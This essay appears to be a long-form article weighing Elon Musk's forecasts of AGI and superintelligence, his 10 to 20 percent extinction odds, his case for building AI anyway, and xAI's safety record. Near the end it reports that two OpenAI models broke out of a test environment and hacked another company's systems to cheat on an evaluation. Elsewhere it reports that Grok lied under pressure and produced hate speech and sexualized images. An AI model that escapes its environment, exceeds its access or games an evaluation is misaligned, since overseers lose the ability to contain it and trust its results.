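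The loudest response that weekend was about the proof more than Musk. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on X that superintelligence was arriving soon, implying that it had not yet arrived. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that was "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and rejected the idea that such AI is inevitable (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Musk, meanwhile, posted that SpaceX would be "using a lot of SI" in the future.

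### What AI could do in November 2026

The best evidence for Musk's forecasts comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for 167 years. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks and produced a proof of some 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Lean's developers certified the proof the day before Musk's post.

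Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, which settled a question from 1979. OpenAI then released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With this exponent, the work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power of 2.25, and no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

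The Riemann proof surely meets the condition Musk set in 2023 for AGI, that a system solve at least one fundamental question. But he set this as a minimum, and a system can meet it while failing at much else. Claude also had help from Alpöge, who guided it at first, then wrote that "Claude began to leave me in awe." VentureBeat concluded that "we are not yet in a post-human Singularity", because people still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and had to make sense of the results.

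The best evidence against him came five days before his post, in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The research group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

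These tasks come from one small organization with specialist staff, so the result does not show that AI is worse than an ordinary office worker. But this is a lenient test of Musk's claim, because superintelligence should far outdo the best humans and Epoch asked only for the work of a competent employee. The tasks were also digital, the kind AI is supposed to do best.

A model can be better at mathematics than at office work because a computer can check a proof. The model can try many approaches, discard those that fail and learn from those that succeed. No program can certify that a research report has picked the right finding, so a model gets much weaker guidance on that kind of work. In response to Altman's claim, an essay from the University of Sydney made the general point that AI already vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do."

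Marcus had attacked the singularity talk on other grounds that summer, complaining in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had said what they meant by the word. He tried several definitions and found that none fitted, including the statistician I. J. Good's from 1965, of a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Of ten tasks he had set for AI in a 2024 bet, he thought it could do "no more than two", but in September he put the number at approximately zero. His tally is evidently a matter of judgement, and both counts came before the November proofs. Those proofs come close to meeting one test in his 2022 bet, putting mathematics into a form that a computer can verify.

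The declaration also conflicts with Musk's own forecasts. In September he expected AI to surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027 at the earliest. For superintelligence to have arrived by 22 November, AI would have had to make more than a year's expected progress in two months, and he gave no sign of thinking it had. He more likely meant that AI had done something no human could, which is true but a much weaker claim than the one he wrote.

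### Other people's dates

Musk's dates look less eccentric than they did in 2024. Demis Hassabis thought then that AGI could arrive by 2030. In October 2026, he expected it within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*. He has proposed a hard test for AGI, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, had kept to nearly the same timeline for almost two decades but moved it forward on 25 November, VentureBeat reported. He now gives a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, will arrive before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026). Musk set the same deadline for a harder goal, AI that is superhuman at anything digital, but gave no odds.

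The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to become better than any human expert before 2029. Musk's outer limit of 2028 covers almost the same period, so Musk treats an outcome that Erdil thinks is unlikely as nearly settled. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Marcus doubts that superintelligence will come this decade.

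AI's progress in 2026 has brought serious forecasters closer to Musk's view, but his earlier dates were still wrong. Hassabis and Legg moved their dates for AGI forward as the evidence came in, while Musk postponed his.

### Which forecasts have failed and which are open

Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 failed, and so did the version with an April 2026 deadline. His January forecast for the end of 2026 has less than four weeks left. On Epoch's evidence, AI will not meet it by any demanding standard, but Musk said only "might", so he can deny having been wrong. The suggestion that xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026 is similarly hedged, and his admission about Grok 4.8 makes it look very unlikely.

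Musk told Diamandis that Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Singju Post (2026), but it was still unreleased in November. Nobody can judge the 10% chance until the model is released. Even then, a miss would prove little, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

The forecasts for the end of 2027 are still unresolved, and the August one is the easiest to test. It says "anything digital", so it will be wrong if people still do even one computer-based job better than AI on 31 December 2027. Progress in 2026 makes it less far-fetched than the 2024 forecast was, but it still seems unlikely, because AI would have to go from falling short of an employee's standard to beating the best specialists at everything digital in 13 months.

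The all-humans forecast is open until 2029, the date Musk first gave, and his later dates count as new forecasts rather than extensions. The 2029 forecast will be the hardest to judge because he has described it both as a quantity of computing power and as a contest against everyone on Earth working together, and AI could pass the first test years before the second. The November 2026 declaration also depends on a definition, since it is false if superintelligence has its usual meaning but true if the word means AI that can prove what no mathematician could.

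## The 10 to 20 percent odds of annihilation, and why Musk builds AI anyway

Musk's odds of an AI disaster are harder to check than his dates for AGI, because the odds usually come without a date and he has described the disaster differently on different occasions. In 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he spoke to reporters of AI killing everyone. Korn's *Elon Musk sees an AI future where 'no job is needed'* reports that he spoke to Rishi Sunak that year only of AI "going bad", which could happen in many ways that leave most people alive.

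The 10 to 20 percent odds date from the Abundance Summit in March 2024, where Musk said there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* noted that he did not explain how he had reached the figure. He did not explain it in any later statement either.

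| Occasion | What might happen | Chance | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, to reporters | AI kills everyone | "Above zero", but low | None |
| November 2023, to Sunak | AI goes bad | "Not zero percent" | None |
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | AI ends humanity | 10 to 20% | None |
| October 2024, Riyadh investment summit | AI "goes bad" | 10 to 20% | None |
| February 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | Annihilation | "Only a 20% chance" | None |
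| March 2025, Ted Cruz's podcast | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 20%, "maybe 10" | 5 to 10 years |
| 2025, X Takeover, a Tesla fan event | An outcome "like Terminator" | About 10% | None |
| July 2026, to The Economist | Unspecified risk from AI and robots | "Not zero" | None |

*Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) is the source for the wording in Riyadh, and PolitiQuote's *I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome* is the source for the fan event. The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* includes the answer to Cruz, a Republican senator.

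Musk gave the same odds to AI going bad as to killer robots wiping out humanity within ten years. The first should be more likely, because killer robots are only one of the ways AI could go bad. He was probably repeating a familiar figure without thinking much about which event it described.

Cruz repeated the figure on *The View* on 9 September 2026, recalling that he had responded, "Holy crap." TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dated the conversation to January 2026. But it took place in March 2025, as Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View'* reported, so the odds Cruz quoted were 18 months old.

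A remark from 2017 sounds much gloomier. Musk showed a documentary about AI to staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and told them there was maybe "a five to 10 percent chance of success." The Independent's *AI is highly likely to destroy humans, Elon Musk warns* added in brackets that he meant success in making AI safe. Futurism's *Elon Musk Claims We Only Have a 10 Percent Chance* read it the same way, but both relied on the same *Rolling Stone* article. Even if their reading is right, the headline about destroying humans goes too far, because an AI can be unsafe without killing everyone. If Musk did mean a 90 percent chance of doom, he has since become far more hopeful and never said why.

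### Why nobody can score the odds

We can check a weather forecaster who often gives a 20% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a fifth of those days, but we have no such series for human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check Musk's forecast, and if it doesn't, he can point out that he always thought survival was more likely.

Survival would still be weak evidence against him. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2035 and another gives 1%. Survival has a probability of 0.80 on the first view and 0.99 on the second. Someone who began by finding the two equally credible should afterwards give the first view a credence of

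0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 0.45

That is a shift of only five percentage points. The period since the Abundance Summit is much shorter, and even at Musk's worst odds humanity would probably have survived it. For now, readers can judge the figure only by the reasons behind it, and the one reason Musk gave was that Hinton thought something similar.

### Other people's odds

Hinton, however, attached a time span to his odds. In 2024 he estimated a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, according to TechRadar. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, put his more recent estimate at 10 to 20% within three decades. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, said in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026).

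Odds over different periods are easier to compare as a risk per year. Assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *T* years means an annual risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*).

| Person | Chance of extinction | Time span | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | 10% | 20 years | 0.5% |
| Hinton, more recent | 10 to 20% | 30 years | 0.4 to 0.7% |
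| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | 10 years | Above 1% |
| Musk to Cruz, March 2025 | 10 to 20% | 5 to 10 years | 1 to 4.4% |

Musk's odds match Hinton's only if one ignores the dates. What Musk told Cruz implies a higher risk per year than either of Hinton's estimates. At the top of his range, the yearly risk is about six times the higher of Hinton's two.

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, thinks Musk's figure is far too low and puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99.999999%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton, thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," which need not mean extinction.

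Surveys of AI researchers have typically produced lower figures than Musk's, though such estimates are rough. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the group AI Impacts, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median rose to 10%. Adding a condition cannot make an event more likely, so the respondents can hardly have worked out their probabilities carefully.

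Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, was franker about this than most. She told Royle that the chance was "not zero" and that anything beyond that was "just me guessing."

### "Let's enjoy the ride"

By July 2026 Musk had stopped giving a number himself. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked him about the odds twice. He had just told her that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years. He said AI would be further above humans in intelligence than humans are above chimpanzees, and that nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge. When she reminded him of an old remark that people would at best become AI's pet Labradors, he replied that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures."

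When she brought up the pause letter, he played it down, as he had at the OpenAI trial. She then quoted his odds from the Cruz interview and asked whether he had changed his mind. Musk said the risk was "not zero" but that he had decided to "look on the bright side", and he described his outlook as "Let's enjoy the ride." He saw no way to stop AI, and thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all."

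Minton Beddoes tried again, asking whether Musk still thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would end humanity. Musk answered that in the long run we are all dead. He described the heat death of the universe, the cold and uniform state in which physicists expect it to end, and said that if this was our fate then "it really is all about the journey." This argument would excuse any risk, and as Minton Beddoes pointed out, ten years is not very far away.

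Musk neither repeated nor withdrew the figure. According to the summary attached to *Elon Musk on AI*, a partial transcript on another site, he "still sees" a 10 to 20 percent chance, but only Minton Beddoes mentioned those numbers in the interview. Later he said that AI could take him from exhilaration to terror within a day, and that he wasn't claiming there was no risk. The Economist remarked that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests."

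### The argument for building it

Musk's case for developing a technology that he thinks might kill everyone runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can stop AI.
2. People who build it have some influence over how it turns out, and spectators have none.
3. The most likely outcome is abundance, so joining in is better than standing aside.

Musk could not stop AI alone. But he told The Economist that the American and Chinese governments had the power to limit the release of a dangerous model, and that the American government should have that power. Washington had already used the threat of export controls to hold back Anthropic's model Mythos, after Amazon warned the White House about it. Holding back one model is much less than halting the whole field, but it suggests that governments could slow AI development.

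His own history also raises doubts about this step. He told Minton Beddoes that founding OpenAI to counter Google, and Anthropic's later split from it, had "really accelerated AI" without his intending it. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration." But the acceleration he described came from starting new labs to compete with existing ones, and he did this again with xAI.

The second step has drawn the most scorn. In August 2026, Musk told staff at the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that his company therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026) asked in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control it.

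Musk told The Economist that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to imagine himself controlling an AI vastly smarter than he is, and that people should instead try to give it good values. Whoever builds such an AI first might determine its values before losing control of it. Musk still believes, as he did when he founded xAI, that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would look after humanity.

But this defence works only if xAI knows how to instil lasting values, and if its AI would be safer than the one that would otherwise come first. Musk said that Anthropic was the current leader and that nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector." If he is right about Anthropic, competition from xAI mainly gives Anthropic a reason to hurry. His argument is stronger if the likely winner is a lab he distrusts, such as OpenAI.

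As for abundance, a good outcome can be the most likely one and still not justify the gamble. Let *A* be how much better abundance would be than life without advanced AI, *L* how much worse extinction would be, and *p* the chance of extinction. Going ahead has the higher expected value only if

(1 − *p*)*A* > *pL*, or *L*/*A* < (1 − *p*)/*p*

Someone who would not press the stop button at 10% odds of extinction must think extinction is less than nine times as bad as abundance is good. At 20%, the limit is four times. Many people would consider the death of everyone alive and the loss of all later generations far worse than that. One might expect Musk to agree, since he says he aims to carry consciousness as far into the future as possible. The calculation also assumes the choice is now or never. A pause that made AI safer would only postpone the abundance, which is a much smaller loss than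 giving it up.

Ibrahim also doubts the abundance Musk predicts. Musk had told The Economist that money would not matter by 2036, but she told Royle that nobody can really predict what such a future looks like.

### Whose risk is it?

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he replied, adding that people could only try to make the bad outcome less likely. *Elon Musk on AI* attributes that last remark to the interviewer, along with an account of creating OpenAI that can only be Musk's. His "yes" might have meant that he would board, or it might just have introduced his next point.

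Even if Musk would board a rocket with those odds, his willingness to risk his own life has no bearing on whether he may risk other people's. Rocket passengers know the odds and choose to fly, and an explosion kills only the people aboard. AI that might end humanity endangers everyone, including billions who never agreed to the risk. Musk's reply that nothing can be done makes him sound as powerless as they are, but he is building AI himself.

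He had blurred the same distinction a year earlier. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Governments do expose people to dangers they have not individually accepted, such as those from roads and power stations, but they do so through a public process, and nobody would license a power station with a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

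### Letting rivals test the models

Musk offered one practical way to reduce the risk. He told The Economist that the leading labs should hold a call about safety every week or every few weeks, and give competitors a week or two to test each new model before its release. Competitors would get access to the model without receiving a copy. If they found a serious danger and the developer did nothing, they would alert the government, which could limit the release. He wanted Chinese labs to take part, and compared the scheme to the way the American film industry rates its own films.

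In 2023 Musk had wanted government to play a larger role. He told Sunak that it should act as a referee, and that nobody proposes a sports game without one, according to a transcript in Skeptic. In 2026 he wanted AI companies to watch one another and involve the government only when one of them refused to stop. He reasoned that officials lack the technical knowledge to judge a new model, while competitors have that knowledge and a motive to find faults.

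Rival labs also have a motive to delay a competitor by exaggerating faults, or to go easy on each other so that every model ships on time. Unlike a film rater, who can watch the whole film, a tester sees only a sample of what a model might do. Still, peer review by rivals would go further than existing practice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, noted that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that does not include xAI, share information about threats but not their unreleased models.

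Musk repeated the proposal at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 15 September, this time naming xAI among the labs that could submit to it. He also mocked OpenAI and Anthropic, complaining that people there say their models have a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, but Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not do so in 2026, partly for safety reasons.

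The jibe fits Musk at least as well. He had already taken SpaceX public, with xAI as part of the company, and Minton Beddoes observed that, judging by its prospectus, SpaceX seemed to expect most of its revenue to come from AI. When he gave his own odds in Riyadh in 2024, xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. Musk can consistently warn about AI while selling shares in it if he believes that AI is coming anyway and that his own lab will handle it better, which is his argument for xAI, but Anthropic can make the same argument.

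### How xAI has handled safety

xAI has not taken the unusual care one would expect if its purpose is to make AI safer than its rivals would. It released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading labs usually publish alongside a new model, and added a short one the following month. Musk thinks truthfulness is the key to AI safety, but the risk management framework xAI adopted in August 2025 set a remarkably loose standard for it, allowing release if a model lied less than half the time on a test of whether it lies under pressure. Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%.

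The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, gave xAI a D in its July 2025 safety index. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

Grok has often failed in public. In May 2025 it brought up a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. That July it posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to stop Grok from posting hate speech. The next day, Musk presented Grok 4 as "the smartest AI in the world" and talked about putting Grok into Tesla's humanoid robots. He had given Cruz his odds on killer robots four months earlier. In January 2026 Grok drew international condemnation for producing sexualized images of real women and of children at users' request.

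None of Grok's failures came close to threatening human survival, and other labs have had serious failures too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation. But Grok's failures bear on Musk's claim to influence, because his company repeatedly failed to make a much weaker AI behave as it wanted.
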